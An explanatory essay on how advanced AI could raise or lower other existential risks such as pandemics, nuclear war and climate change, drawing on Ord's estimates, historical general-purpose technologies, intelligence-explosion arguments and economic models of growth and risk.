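# How Advanced AI Raises or Lowers the Other Existential Risks

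## What are the other existential risks, and how can AI change them?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can raise or lower the risk of catastrophes that do not involve machines escaping human control, and a single ability can do both. Expert knowledge of viruses is an example. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, warned that language models such as ChatGPT make it easier for people with bad intentions to learn how to engineer and release a pathogen. Defenders need much the same knowledge. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes AI screening systems that would stop malicious people from synthesising new pandemic viruses, and AI-assisted surveillance that would detect a dangerous virus early enough to contain it. Whether AI makes a catastrophic pandemic more likely depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, and when. Its effect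 on the risks from nuclear war, extreme climate change, asteroid strikes and technologies that nobody has invented yet is similarly uncertain.

### What makes a risk existential

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some existential outcomes would leave people alive, such as the stagnation, dystopia and unrecoverable social collapse mentioned in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022). A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, commonly set at 10 percent or more, but need not be existential. According to figures Ord gave in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the Black Death killed between 5 and 14 percent of the people then alive. That probably makes it a global catastrophe, but it was not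 existential, because Europe recovered.

Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come well before anyone dies. If a large asteroid were on its way, that moment would be the last day people could still launch a mission to deflect it or start storing enough food. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should be based on lost potential or on lost expected value (the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability). A ruined world with a one-in-a-million chance of full recovery has, strictly speaking, kept its potential but lost nearly all its expected value.

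The other existential risks are all existential risks except AI systems themselves taking over or destroying humanity. A terrorist building a virus with a chatbot's help therefore counts as a pandemic risk.

### Ord's estimates

The usual list of existential risks comes from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his best estimate of the chance that each one would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

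| Source of risk | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
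| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **All existential risks** | **1 in 6** |

The estimate of total natural risk has the best support. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the record points to a natural risk below roughly 1 in 2,000 per century. One objection is that only survivors can look back at such a record, so they will always find it reassuring. Ord replies that if the risk were high, nearly everyone who ever asked the question would be asking it early in their species' history, whereas humans are asking it after 2,000 centuries. He admits that this kind of reasoning gets complicated.

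The argument does not apply to nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century, or to engineered viruses. Ord also excludes naturally arising pandemics from his total for natural risk, since disease can now spread through a far more connected world. Similarly, *Extinction of the human species* rates extinction from threats outside human activity as extremely unlikely, based on fairly robust data, but finds much greater uncertainty about human-made threats. The review finds it unclear from the literature whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly kill everyone.

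So the lower half of the table is one author's judgement. Ord published numbers because a phrase like "serious risk" could mean one in a million or one in ten. He wanted to get the order of magnitude right and did not expect his arguments to force anyone to the same figures. His total of 1 in 6 assumes that people will notice the dangers and respond; if they mostly go on ignoring them, he thought the total would be nearer 1 in 3. His number for AI is the product of two guesses: an even chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 1-in-5 chance that they then lose control of the future.

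Other people's estimates vary enormously. The researcher Michael Aird collected dozens of them in a database in 2020 and warned that many of the estimators had seen one another's numbers. For engineered pandemics, participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median of 2 percent for extinction by 2100, close to Ord's 3 percent. James Fodor, replying to Ord, put the chance of extinction at 0.0002 percent, more than ten thousand times lower, though he added that nobody should take such estimates, including his own, very seriously. Researchers also disagree about which risks are greater. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas Pamlin and Armstrong in 2015 put the risk from nuclear war at fifty times that from synthetic biology. If AI turns out to affect mainly biological risk, that effect is large on Ord's figures and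 close to negligible on Pamlin and Armstrong's.

Ord revisited his list almost four years after the book was published. He didn't update his numbers, because he had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten and thought none had moved that far, but he did say which risks had risen or fallen. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower middle of the range that scientists had considered, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the prospect of growing arsenals, and the departure of a foundation that had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on arms reduction. He saw many changes in pandemic and AI risk, but no clear overall direction.

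Ord also pointed out that the two pieces of good climate news were different in kind. Lower emissions reduced the danger, while the narrower range for warming showed that the danger had been smaller all along. AI can contribute in either way, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, software that finds asteroids in telescope images may help people identify which ones they need to deflect, but it does not deflect them.

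### AI as a risk factor and as a security factor

A risk factor raises the probability of existential catastrophe without itself being one. War between great powers is the standard example. Such a war might leave most people alive but push governments to develop new weapons of mass destruction, or destroy the cooperation needed to deal with other risks. A security factor lowers the probability of existential catastrophe, and Ord suggests that good education may be one such factor.

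To measure a factor, Ord compares the total existential risk, from every cause, at two levels of that factor:

*contribution = P(catastrophe, with the factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe, with the factor at its best level)*

Subtracting the current risk from the risk at a factor's worst level gives the amount by which risk would grow if that factor deteriorated. Both calculations work for security factors too. Ord guessed that a guarantee against great-power war would remove about a tenth of this century's existential risk, which he put at 1 in 6. That reduction is 1 in 60, or between one and two percentage points, which is at least a hundred times the risk from all natural causes together. He estimated that climate change contributes 0.1 percentage points as a direct threat and between 0.1 and 1 point as a risk factor, mainly by straining governments and using up their capacity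 to solve other problems. These contributions overlap, so they can't be added together to get the total risk.

AI can affect risk factors, such as great-power war, as well as the risks themselves. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a new great-power war at about one in three over roughly 30 years. Its author thinks advanced AI could shift the balance of power in ways that make war more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued in 2022 that even the AI of that time could worsen such factors. They suggested that a race between the United States and China for the lead in AI could sour relations, draw money into autonomous weapons and make it harder to agree on anything else. They described possible causal paths without estimating how much risk those paths add, and deliberately left out AI's benefits. Forethought discusses benefits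 such as forecasts that give governments earlier warning and automated negotiators that find agreements human diplomats miss.

Ord's measure fits AI less neatly than great-power war, because the best level of war is plainly zero, while nobody knows the best level of AI. Ord allows for quantities that raise risk over one part of their range and lower it over another, and AI seems to be one of them. Its effect also depends heavily on who has it and which abilities arrive first. A single figure for "AI as a risk factor" would hide these differences, so it is more informative to consider one risk and one use of AI at a time.

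### State risks and step risks

Time matters as well, because only some risks accumulate. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Asteroid impact is a state risk because each year that humanity spends on one planet without a way to deflect large asteroids adds to the total risk. When the probabilities are small, the total is nearly proportional to time, so a natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century comes to about 1 in 1,000 over ten centuries. A step risk is one that humanity runs once, while passing through a transition. The usual example is the creation of the first AI that far surpasses human beings.

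McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks to ask when advanced AI should arrive. Waiting increases a state risk, but it can reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare. Delaying AI therefore gives researchers longer to make it safe, but also leaves the world exposed for longer to every danger that a safe AI could have removed.

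### Four points at which AI can act

To end humanity's prospects, a disaster has to start, spread across the world, overcome people's response and leave any survivors unable to recover. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, describes three layers of defence: prevention, response before the disaster reaches global scale, and resilience if it does. The middle layer is worth splitting into how far a disaster spreads and how well people deal with it, because AI can change the first without changing the second.

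A disaster must get past every layer, so the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an outbreak has a 1-in-10 chance of starting this century, a 1-in-10 chance of then going global, and a 1-in-100 chance of then overwhelming both response and recovery. The existential risk is 1 in 10,000. An AI tool that halves any one of these chances halves the risk. But if AI also makes the outbreak ten times more likely to start, the risk rises to five times its original level.

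AI can change how many people are able to cause a disaster. Very few people want to, as Ord observes, but the more people who can, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. AI can also help prevent disasters, for instance by checking that states comply with a weapons treaty. Forethought suggests that governments might admit an AI inspector if they could trust it not to leak their secrets.

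How far a virus spreads depends a great deal on how early it is detected. Laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater and look for an unknown virus whose numbers are growing exponentially, possibly before anyone has symptoms. AI could speed up that search, but it could also help someone design a virus that passes more easily from person to person.

How well people respond to a pandemic depends on both technology and politics. During Covid-19, several teams had vaccines ready within a year, though experts had generally expected the work to take at least a couple of years. But political unity, according to Ord, lasted only a few months. AI might speed up vaccine design and still weaken the overall response if it also generates so much disinformation that people stop trusting the vaccine.

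There is the least evidence about how AI would affect recovery from a catastrophe. Survivors with a working computer could ask an AI system how to make fertiliser or repair a generator. But if their society had left such work to machines for a generation and the machines had stopped, they might be worse off than if they had never had AI.

### Present systems, transformative AI and superintelligence

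By late 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the system plans and carries out a long series of steps on a computer, alone or with other agents. These systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, can find and exploit security flaws, and do a growing share of AI research. Language models have also solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, although Ord once thought the models might level off near the ability of the people whose writing they learn from. In biology, scientists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Ord wrote his book; a few years later DeepMind's AlphaFold, a more specialised system, had supplied 200 million. Methods for aligning AI systems, so that they reliably pursue what their designers or users intend, remain imperfect.

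The right measure for these systems is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had. The same model may give different amounts of uplift to a terrorist, a vaccine designer and an intelligence analyst.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It does not need to be better than people at everything, since automating a large part of scientific research would probably be enough. Measuring how much such AI helps with single tasks is too narrow a way to judge its effect on the other existential risks, because medicine, clean energy and weapons would all advance faster at once, and the balance of power between states could shift within a few years.

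Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to eliminate all further existential risks, which would end what some writers call the time of perils. An unaligned one might cause human extinction, which would make the other risks irrelevant.

An answer for one of these three kinds of AI may be wrong for the others, and the answers differ more for some risks than for others. Present systems already matter for pandemics, because much of what an attacker or a defender needs is knowledge. No present system can stop a supervolcano from erupting, and removing that danger with AI would probably require something close to superintelligence.

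## What did earlier general-purpose technologies do to catastrophic risk?

Like AI, steam power, electricity, industrial chemistry and computing each affected many dangers at once, making some disasters less deadly and other disasters possible. They are general-purpose technologies, a category that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) lists three features of such technologies that economists largely agree on. They keep improving, they spread through most of the economy and do many kinds of work there, and most of their benefits depend on changes in other technologies. Screws lack the second feature, because nearly every industry uses them but only to fasten things together. Electricity illustrates the third. A factory that only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains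 came when factories gave each machine its own motor, instead of driving them all by shafts and belts from one engine.

Historians disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose, but almost all their lists include steam, electricity and computing. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) adds chemical engineering, which enabled the mass production of both fertiliser and explosives.

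### Steam, electricity, ammonia and computers

At first, people used steam engines only to pump water out of mines, but by the early nineteenth century the engines were also driving factories, railways and warships. Railways could carry grain to places where the harvest had failed, and *How Does Trade Openness Affect Real Income Volatility?* (2010) suggests that in colonial India they virtually eliminated the effect of rainfall on famine deaths. Northern China had similar droughts in the 1870s and the 1920s. The first killed 9 to 13 million people and the second about half a million, and Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) attributes much of the difference to the transport links built in between. But steam engines ran on coal, and burning coal, and later oil and gas, is the main cause of climate change, a danger that took well over a century to become apparent.

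Electricity helped people warn one another of disasters and coordinate relief, and it helped armies coordinate too. The Prussian army's telegraph service helped it mobilise quickly in 1870. By 1914 about half the ships in the British battle fleet could each fire their guns together from a single trigger, and during the First World War British radio intelligence tracked German submarines. None of these uses could have threatened humanity by itself, but they made larger and better-coordinated wars possible. *Extinction of the human species* mentions both nuclear bombs and the tools for coordinating their wide-scale use when it describes the dangers that the last century of science created.

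Industrial chemistry has the starkest record, because the same reaction produced both the benefit and the harm. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber patented a way to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, and Carl Bosch then developed it on an industrial scale. Ammonia is the raw material for nitrogen fertiliser. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that fertiliser made this way was feeding 48 percent of humanity by 2008. The estimate assumes that without the extra nitrogen, other improvements would still have raised farm productivity by 20 percent between 1950 and 2000.

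Ammonia is also the raw material for most explosives. When war broke out in 1914, the first ammonia plant switched from fertiliser to artillery explosives, and American Scientist credits this industry with keeping Germany in the war despite a naval blockade that cut off its supply of Chilean nitrate. Haber's process may therefore have denied the Allies a quick victory, although he had thought that new explosives and chemical weapons would be humane because they would shorten the war. Erisman et al. link ammonia-based munitions to between 100 and 150 million deaths in the twentieth century's armed conflicts. That figure seems to include nearly everyone who died in those wars, many of whom would have died even without Haber's invention. Dependence on ammonia fertiliser also creates a risk, since a catastrophe that shut down the world's ammonia plants would now threaten the food supply of about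 half of humanity.

Computing was used for weapons first. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, to calculate artillery tables, but its engineers finished it too late for the Second World War. Its first job, on 10 December 1945, was a problem from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. According to the American Physical Society's history article *December 1945*, the program probably calculated how to ignite a hydrogen bomb, though it remains classified. *From Mars to Minerva* (Seidel, 1996) reports that the weapons laboratories' spending on computers later benefited science in general.

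In 1950 a team assembled by the mathematician John von Neumann used ENIAC to make the first successful computer weather forecast. A 24-hour forecast took the machine about 24 hours. *The First Numerical Weather Prediction on ENIAC* (2011) reports that von Neumann had already worked on atmospheric simulations of nuclear explosions, and that the hope of using weather control as a weapon helped attract military funding. Forecasts have since saved many lives. Cyclones in Bangladesh could once kill hundreds of thousands of people in a year, but they have killed far fewer in recent years, with better warning and response. Computers also monitor for missile attacks, and have sometimes raised false alarms.

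Nuclear fission did more than any of these four technologies to increase the number of people a war could kill, but it is not strictly general-purpose. Ding and Dafoe point out that it has few military applications, essentially just the weapons, and that a country can maintain a strong arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry. Reactors supply the whole economy with power, but they do so through electricity, which coal can also provide. Fission weapons did depend on general-purpose technologies, because enriching uranium for the first bombs took enormous amounts of electricity and a great deal of chemical engineering. Leaving fission out would therefore make the general-purpose technologies look safer than they were.

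### The fall in ordinary losses

Deaths from natural disasters have fallen steeply. *Natural disaster death rates fell by over 90% in the last century* (Gresser, 2023) gives the following annual averages. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Period | Deaths per year | World population | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 524,000 | 2 billion | 26 |
| 1970s | 99,000 | 4 billion | 2.5 |
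| Early 2020s | 13,000 | 8 billion | 0.16 |

Early records omit many small and medium-sized disasters, so the true fall in disaster deaths may be larger than the recorded one. Records of deaths from heat are still poor. Deaths fell because people got better forecasts, stronger buildings, more productive farms and faster help from abroad. Our World in Data's *Natural Disasters* finds that the hazards did not weaken.

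Deaths from famine fell similarly. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, which covers famines that killed more than 100,000 people, estimates 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. That is a drop from about 1.3 million a year to less than 0.2 million, mainly because each famine killed fewer people. The number of famines fell only a little, from about five starting per decade before 1950 to about four per decade since.

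Technology explains only part of the decline in famine deaths. The Chinese government's actions caused the Great Leap Forward famine of 1959–61, which killed about 30 million people long after railways and ammonia fertiliser had become available. During Bangladesh's 1974 famine, food prices soared even though the amount of food per person had not dropped significantly. Modern famines mostly come from war or the abuse of power, so peace and democracy account for much of the decline. The trend can also reverse. Famine killed as many people in the latest five years of the data as in all of the 1990s.

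### The growth of the worst possible loss

For most of history, the only things that could have killed everyone were natural. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turn Ord's argument from humanity's long survival into a yearly limit on those dangers. If the chance of extinction in any year is a small constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is

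*P(survival) = e^(−μt)*

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If *μ*, the annual probability of extinction from natural causes, were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be roughly one in a million, so *μ* is almost certainly lower. If *μ* were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 1 in 10, so the evidence that *μ* is below that figure is weaker. Applying the same 1 in 10 threshold to the two million years since the genus *Homo* originated lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000 a year. That is about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's estimate for all natural risks.

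Other evidence also suggests that the natural risk of extinction is low. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit Earth only about once in 6 million years. Supereruptions are more frequent, happening every 17,000 years by one estimate, but most probably could not cause extinction. Communities in South Africa thrived through the largest of the past two million years, which happened about 74,000 years ago.

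The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, and within a few decades governments had built enough to kill a large share of humanity in one war. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. If so, even Kennedy's lower figure implies that the risk of extinction that year would have been about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, and 1962 was unusually dangerous, but the comparison shows that a man-made risk can be small and still exceed all the natural ones.

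Average death tolls do not capture this change. At the death rate of the 1920s, natural disasters would now kill about 2.1 million people a year instead of 13,000. Suppose the technology that lowered the rate also made possible a nuclear war that would kill 4 billion. A 1 in 1,900 chance of that war each year would cancel the whole gain, because one 1,900th of 4 billion is about 2.1 million. Yet people who lived with that risk for 70 years would have a 96 percent chance of never seeing the war, and their statistics would show only the fall in disaster deaths. An average over past years cannot include a loss that has not happened yet, and if the loss were extinction, nobody would be left to record it.

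### Can survivors trust the record?

That last point has led some researchers to doubt even the record of natural disasters. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate the probability of disasters that could have prevented their own existence. Suppose that a huge eruption has a 1-in-2 chance of happening in a given million years and that humanity has a 1-in-10 chance of surviving it. Out of 200 such worlds, we would expect 100 to have no eruption and 100 to have one, with people surviving in 10 of those. Only 10 of the 110 inhabited worlds, or 9 percent, would then have an eruption in their past, which understates the real 50 percent chance by a factor of 5.5. The paper concludes that the historical record deserves no confidence for disasters that nobody would survive.

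Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Worlds where deadly eruptions are common seldom last, so long survival is evidence that such eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this effect cancels the bias, so a long record of eruptions is as good a guide to how likely they are as a long series of coin tosses is to the chance of heads. The example with 200 worlds assumes that the chance is 1 in 2, but people who do not know the chance can learn about it from having survived.

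Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reach a similar result by a different method, modelling how long a species takes to produce members who can study their own past. If that depends on a single chance step, the bias never raises their limits by as much as a factor of two because, as Ord argued, most observers in a very dangerous world would look back on a short history. The bias becomes severe only if such observers almost never appear early in a species' history. They think this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

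So survivorship bias barely distorts the estimates of natural risk. It matters even less for most nuclear wars, which would leave many witnesses. But the nuclear record is short. When applied to the 81 years since 1945, the formula used for natural extinction rules out only an annual chance of all-out nuclear war above about 1 in 35, by the weaker standard.

### From steam engines to AI

Optimists about AI can point out that two centuries of powerful inventions have left people much safer from hunger, storms and floods, and that none of those inventions has destroyed civilisation. Societies also usually had time to adapt. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to change military power in the same broad and gradual way, as armed forces find uses for it and train people to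 work with it.

The sample of earlier general-purpose technologies is tiny, and the cases are not independent, since computers need electricity and early electricity came largely from steam. The delays between invention and effect also varied a great deal. Ammonia synthesis went from patent to artillery shells in six years, and the first atomic bombs followed the discovery of fission by less than seven. A technology can take decades to transform an economy and still produce a dangerous weapon early on. AI may shorten these delays, because it can speed up invention. If some future invention would devastate civilisation by default, as Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis supposes, faster research could reach it before anyone had prepared.

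Earlier generations did not foresee the worst consequences of their inventions. A US government survey in the late 1940s estimated that about 100 mainframe computers would meet the whole country's needs. A century ago, hardly anyone would have considered nuclear war or climate change a serious threat to humanity. No one could have predicted fission from the safety record of steam and electricity up to 1938.

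The record is therefore good evidence that AI will reduce the common kinds of loss, at least where governments want to prevent them, but poor evidence about the worst case. AI also can't reduce natural extinction risk by much, because eliminating all of it would remove a danger of perhaps 1 in 8,700 per century. One new weapon as dangerous as Ord thinks nuclear war is, at 1 in 1,000, would add more than eight times that much risk.

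## Will faster science bring the defences or the dangers first?

If AI speeds up research in general, new weapons and new defences will both arrive sooner. Their order matters as much as their speed, because a defence that arrives a year after the weapon it counters leaves the world exposed for that year.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Its argument starts from how fast the inputs to research are growing.

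| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the largest models | 4.5 times |
| Efficiency of the training algorithms | 3 times |
| Efficiency of running a model of a given ability | 10 times |
| Computing power available for running models | 2.5 times |
| Human research effort | 1.04 times |

Multiplying the two figures for running models gives 25, so the number of AI "researchers" of a fixed ability that the world could run grows about 25-fold a year. That is growth of 2,400 percent, or 600 times the 4 percent rate for human researchers. This growth makes little difference to science while AI does only a small part of the work. But once AI systems can together do as much research as all human scientists, total research effort will grow at roughly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and possibly within one.

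Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and often duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, or slightly less than a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger once AI matches human researchers, and the other trends slow by about 30 percent. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in ten years. They also give roughly even odds to a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve their successors' algorithms and progress keeps accelerating without more hardware, but their conclusion does not depend on one.

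MacAskill and Moorhouse expect weapons such as engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones. One deadly drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. If robots could build the factories that make more robots, states could also afford far larger nuclear arsenals. Atomically precise manufacturing, a more speculative possibility, would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place and could make medicines or weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect protective inventions too, but think the yearly risk of a global catastrophe would rise significantly for many years.

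Institutions would not speed up as much as science. If the century from 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first bomb test, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. History would have taken the same course if people had also thought and negotiated ten times as fast, but human thought, elections and treaty talks would have kept much of their old pace. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led the US government to a much riskier decision.

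### Experiments, capital and regulation

The obvious objection is that research involves more than thinking. Cells take days to grow and drug trials take years. Laboratories and pilot plants cost money, and without more of them, each extra AI researcher contributes less. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average rate of progress is what matters, so mathematics, software and simulation could supply a century's worth even if medicine did not advance. They add that AI could design much better experiments and extract more from old data. To allow for the bottlenecks, they raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, and their conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. The size of that allowance is a guess, though, and some experiments may have no substitute, however much thinking AI does.

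The reply about averages also does little to settle which inventions come first. Regulators require trials before millions of people receive a vaccine, but a terrorist can release a new virus without approval. If AI speeds up design much more than testing, manufacturing and approval, average progress could rise tenfold while the gap between some dangers and their defences widens. Bottlenecks sometimes help the defence. A state that wants more nuclear weapons still needs uranium or plutonium, and other governments may notice its factories.

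The best evidence from 2026 concerns research on AI itself, where most experiments are computations. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The models' scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

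Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if the estimates are right, a doubling in one field that suits AI unusually well is far less than a tenfold speed-up across all technology. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which supports the early steps of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold, which would mean that Anthropic was slow to recognise the acceleration even though it was watching for it.

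### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Faster research is worrying partly because some possible inventions may be unmanageable. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because nobody knows how to make the world forget an invention.

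Nuclear weapons turned out to need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. It was lucky that bombs were hard to make, since physicists had no control over this and could not have known it before they understood fission.

His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that some would use a destructive technology even at great cost to themselves. A black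 ball could also be a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first, which could push even cautious governments into war.

Nobody has shown that there is an undiscovered technology that would, by default, destroy the civilization that invents it. If there is one, AI would probably lead people to it sooner. Faster research does not by itself change which technologies are possible, but it does change how much time people have to prepare between discoveries and how long they live with each danger before finding a remedy.

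### Could faster growth lower the total risk?

Some economic models suggest that living with dangers for less time could matter more than having less time to prepare. The original version comes from Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, and has this formula at its centre:

*hazard = constant × consumption^e × safety^(−b)*

The hazard is the probability of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that humanity has survived so far. Consumption is the world's total output of ordinary goods, and it stands in for the dangerous technologies that make that output possible. Safety is the total output of things that reduce risk, such as better laboratory protection or locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The constant sets the overall level of danger. The exponent *e* is the percentage by which the hazard rises when consumption grows by 1 percent, and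 *b* is the percentage by which it falls when safety grows by 1 percent.

If consumption and safety both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(e−b). When *e* is smaller than *b*, growth makes the world safer even if people never increase the share of resources they spend on safety. When *e* is larger, that share has to rise to keep the hazard from growing. For example, if *e* is 1.2 and *b* is 1, doubling both consumption and safety raises the hazard by about 15 percent, and keeping the hazard constant while consumption doubles requires 2.3 times as much safety. In the model, catastrophe becomes inevitable if *e* exceeds *b* by too much and research gets harder too quickly.

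Between these extremes, risk can rise and then fall. People in a poor society gain a lot from extra consumption, so they accept dangerous technologies that raise it. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, while the lives they could lose become more valuable to them. So they move workers and scientists into safety work, even if they care little about distant generations. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and have proposed a similar one for pollution. Risk starts to fall in time only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks fast enough as people get richer.

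Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a revised version with a different model, explain why acceleration might help. If the hazard depends on the level of technology, then

*total risk = sum, over all technology levels, of hazard per year × years spent at that level*

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves that level's contribution to total risk. Staying at today's level would eventually end in catastrophe, because even a small annual risk adds up if it never falls. In an illustrative simulation where the risk is now 0.1 percent a year and peaks around 2050, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

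This result holds for state risks. Bostrom's urn is closer to a series of step risks, because the danger comes from making each new invention. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this case by letting the hazard per year grow with the speed of progress raised to some power *z*. The time spent at each technology level is proportional to 1/speed, so the total risk without any policy response is proportional to speed^(z−1). If *z* is 1, the total risk is the same at any speed and only the dates change. If *z* is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse's description of overwhelmed institutions is a reason to expect *z* to be above 1, at least when progress is very fast.

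Uneven acceleration is another problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology multiplies the hazard while separate safety policies improve at their own fixed pace:

*hazard = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)*

Here *t* is time, the first term is the danger from technology, and the second is the protection from policy. If *k* is 0.5, the hazards add up to a finite total, so humanity may survive indefinitely. If faster research raises *k* to 1.5 and policy does not respond, the total becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. An AI boom that multiplied inventions without speeding up governments would resemble this example more than the balanced acceleration in the main model. In the latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. That is a good argument against permanent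 stagnation, but it does not show that a tenfold speed-up would be safe.

### Thorstad's objections

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's early model, in which consumption drives the hazard, as it does with climate change. People who think existential risk is high worry mostly about AI and engineered pathogens, which become more dangerous as technology advances, however much people consume. Technology can also raise the hazard as well as lower it, and some safety technologies carry risks of their own, so moving scientists into the safety sector might not reduce the hazard much.

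Thorstad also doubts that societies will spend the right amount on safety. Each country pays the full cost of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit, so each prefers to leave the work to others. Frequent elections and human biases also make governments neglect distant dangers. Real governments might therefore fail to end the time of perils, the limited period of high risk before lasting safety, even if a rational planner would succeed.

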